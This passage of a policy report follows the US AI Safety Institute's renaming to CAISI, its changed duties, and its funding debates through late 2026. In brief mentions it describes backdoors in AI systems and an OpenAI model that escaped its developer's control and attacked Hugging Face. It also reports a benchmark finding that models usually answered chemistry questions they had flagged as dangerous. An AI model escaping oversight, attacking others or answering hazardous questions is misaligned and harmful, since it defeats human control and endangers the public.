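Much of the technical work carried over. The department's examples of demonstrable risks were cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and AISI had already set up a taskforce with other agencies in November 2024 to test models for similar dangers. CAISI stayed inside NIST and still could not require companies to submit models.

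The largest additions concerned other countries. CAISI was to compare American systems with those of adversaries and look for backdoors (hidden ways to control a system or make it misbehave). It was also to represent American interests against foreign rules. This was a more adversarial role than AISI's, which had been to build a network of similar institutes.

The list no longer included authenticating AI-generated content or advancing a general science of AI safety. The emphasis on demonstrable risks could also have displaced research into dangers that nobody had yet observed, such as a model escaping its developer's control. But the department gave its three risks only as examples, so CAISI's staff could still study others.

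### Did money drive the change?

Lutnick gave political reasons for the change, saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that these standards would no longer limit innovators. This was a weak complaint about AISI, since the institute regulated nobody and companies could ignore its guidance. Carvao (2025), writing at Harvard's Kennedy School the day after the announcement, found the language somewhat contradictory, because Lutnick also promised that CAISI would keep AI systems secure to national security standards.

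Lutnick and his department did not mention money. They gave the institute several new duties without new funds, rather than narrowing its duties as one might expect if they were adapting it to a tight budget.

Supporters and critics also attributed the change to policy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had lobbied for NIST's AI money in January, welcomed what it called the continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that the group credited bipartisan support for this. In July, Carvao argued that the new name marked a deeper turn away from long-term risk and public accountability and toward speed and global competition.

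Supporters were mostly right about the testing, which changed less than the name did. Carvao was also right that the administration had changed the testing's purpose. Axios described the institute as changing its identity while Trump, Republican cabinet secretaries and Congress worked out their AI strategy.

Funding may still have influenced the renaming indirectly. AISI had no authorizing statute and no guaranteed minimum budget, and it had just come close to losing staff, so its managers had good reason to show that it could serve the new administration's priorities. But this weakness dated from 2023 and 2024, and a regular appropriation in March 2025 would not have removed it unless Congress had also written the institute into law.

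### The budget for FY2026

A month before the renaming, the administration proposed cutting NIST's budget by $325 million in FY2026, or 28 percent of its 2025 total. The administration's stated reason was that NIST had funded awards for curricula that advanced "a radical climate agenda", according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. About $125 million of the cut would have come from the STRS account, in areas including cybersecurity and privacy. That account also funds CAISI, so the proposal put pressure on the center's funding even though it did not single the center out.

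A House subcommittee set the request aside and proposed $1.28 billion for NIST, nearly $123 million more than in 2025. The bill had $980 million for the STRS account, but this again included earmarks, with nearly $273 million going to projects chosen by lawmakers. That would have left about $707 million for NIST's own research, $150 million less than in 2025 and slightly less than the administration had requested.

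The final law provided more money. After a record-long government shutdown, the House passed a compromise 397 to 28 and the Senate passed it 82 to 15. Trump signed it on 23 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*. The STRS account rose by $392 million to $1,249.2 million, though part of the increase went to earmarks, which had been absent in 2025.

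Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the explanatory statement on AI, in which the committees told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on its existing AI research and measurement work and "up to" $10 million on expanding its AI efforts through CAISI. The statement therefore guaranteed CAISI no minimum amount. The quoted wording doesn't specify whether the $10 million was part of the $55 million or additional to it. If it was part, NIST's AI budget had barely grown from $51.0 million in 2025.

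CAISI's limit stayed the same for a third year, even though Congress had written a full appropriation this time and had much more money to distribute. The committees also tightened their control by requiring agencies to get prior approval before cutting or reprogramming any program listed in the statement, so NIST probably could not have raised CAISI's share much on its own.

### What the new duties would cost

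In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which gave CAISI a much larger role. IFP sorted the center's tasks under the plan and Lutnick's announcement into four groups: bringing AI experts into government, developing evaluations and standards, running those evaluations while monitoring AI progress, and sharing the findings with industry and other countries. The tasks included working with the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, running hackathons, and helping to create a center where operators of critical infrastructure could report AI-enabled attacks. The plan's recommendations were not legally binding on CAISI and came with no appropriation.

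In 2026, IFP estimated the cost of two versions of the center. A "limited" version would need $26 million a year. It could run basic evaluations of new American and foreign models for the most serious risks, but would leave many secondary tasks undone. An "equipped" version, able to do everything in the plan, would need $84 million. IFP estimated that CAISI had about $15 million at the time, including money from the Technology Modernization Fund.

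To reach these figures, IFP interviewed people at leading evaluation organizations and compared its staffing assumptions with those of similar bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. It assumed every employee would earn $195,200 a year, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale, and multiplied that by 1.8 to cover benefits and other costs, for a total of about $350,000 each. It assumed one support employee for every six to ten technical staff. It then added 10 percent for overhead, and on top of that 10 percent for contracts and grants and 8 percent for computing. At those rates, $84 million would pay for roughly 185 people and $26 million for fewer than 60.

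The estimate therefore depends mainly on a judgment about how many people each task needs. IFP also wants the center to grow, and it concedes that its flat salary overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior researchers. But even the equipped version allows less than $6 million a year for computing. That looks low for a center meant to test every important model repeatedly, so the larger figure is not obviously inflated.

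IFP suggested several ways to find the money without a larger appropriation. NIST could shift funds from its other laboratories, which IFP thought could supply a meaningful share of the new money. The Department of Commerce could use a fund it keeps for one-time expenses. Other agencies could pay CAISI for evaluations, though IFP considered this only a stopgap. Congress could also create a foundation to accept private donations for NIST's work. The foundation would add to CAISI's appropriation without replacing it, and donations from industry would raise questions about CAISI's independence, since it tests industry's products.

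### Proposals for 2027 and later

By 2026 the administration also wanted a larger center. Its FY2027 request included $27 million for CAISI, with an $11 million base plus $16 million for faster testing of new models, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress. The request nearly matched IFP's limited version. At the same time, the administration sought a 9 percent cut to the departments and agencies in the same spending bill.

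The House Appropriations Committee (2026) offered less. In its report on the FY2027 bill, it allowed CAISI up to $15 million, but part of that was for a new grant program on securing AI chips and verifying their location. The committee also wanted, within 180 days of the bill becoming law, a framework for managing the risks of AI in federal agencies, and linked this work to CAISI. Testing would therefore have received less than the $5 million increase suggests. The committee proposed $1 billion for the STRS account, of which about $275 million appears to be earmarks. That would leave about $725 million for NIST's own research, well below the flat 2025 level.

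Other lawmakers tried to give the center a permanent legal basis. In June 2026, the House Science Committee voted 29–0 to approve H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act. The bill would authorize $20 million a year from FY2027 to FY2032 and rename the center again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). It would also let the Commerce Secretary study whether to move the center out of NIST or make it a separate agency, according to the text published by the House Science Committee (2026).

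Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called his own figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year. He withdrew it, conceding that nobody could yet say exactly how much the center needed. Brian Babin, the Republican chairman, also favored a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment.

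Obernolte returned to the subject at a hearing in July, the same week OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped the company's control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He said the center would probably need close to $100 million a year. Michael Kratsios, the President's science and technology adviser, agreed that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. His main argument was that the experts CAISI wants can earn far more in industry.

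| Proposal or estimate | $ million a year | Kind of figure |
|---|---:|---|
| Allowance, FY2024 to FY2026 | up to 10 | Limit set by appropriators |
| House committee, FY2027 | up to 15 | Proposed limit |
| H.R. 9363 | 20 | Authorization, supplies no money |
| IFP, limited center | 26 | Cost estimate |
| President's request, FY2027 | 27 | Request to Congress |
| IFP, equipped center | 84 | Cost estimate |
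| Obernolte | close to 100 | Sponsor's judgment |

Two broader bills also covered the center. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, drafted the House's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which would combine a statute for CAISI with federal preemption of many state AI laws. The center's future could then depend on the much more contested question of preemption. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) reused the name of the 2024 bill and devoted part of Title I to the center. None of these bills appears to have become law by early December 2026.

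### The center in late 2026

In April 2026 the administration hired a director for CAISI and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). By October the center had its third name, CAISSI, whose last two letters stand for "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI.

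The center had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), two former officials said the administration had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political officials could soften or suppress findings that embarrassed the technology industry. Others thought closer ties to the President might bring the center more influence and money. The center's budget was still $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

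The center continued to work with companies. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, the first benchmark from the February 2025 agreement. It has 600 questions on a subject the government chose, chemistry that people could use for good or harm. FedScoop reported that Scale tested about 30 advanced models and found that they usually answered even when they identified a question as potentially dangerous. Partnerships like this let a small center produce more tests than it could build alone, but they also make it depend on companies that sell testing services.

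The center's budget for FY2027 was still unsettled. On 12 November the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its version of the bill that funds NIST. The committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST but no separate figure for the center. Another continuing resolution was funding the government until 11 December, and negotiations were still under way, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. If Congress extends that resolution for the whole year without an exception, the center's allowance will probably stay at about $10 million for a fourth year.
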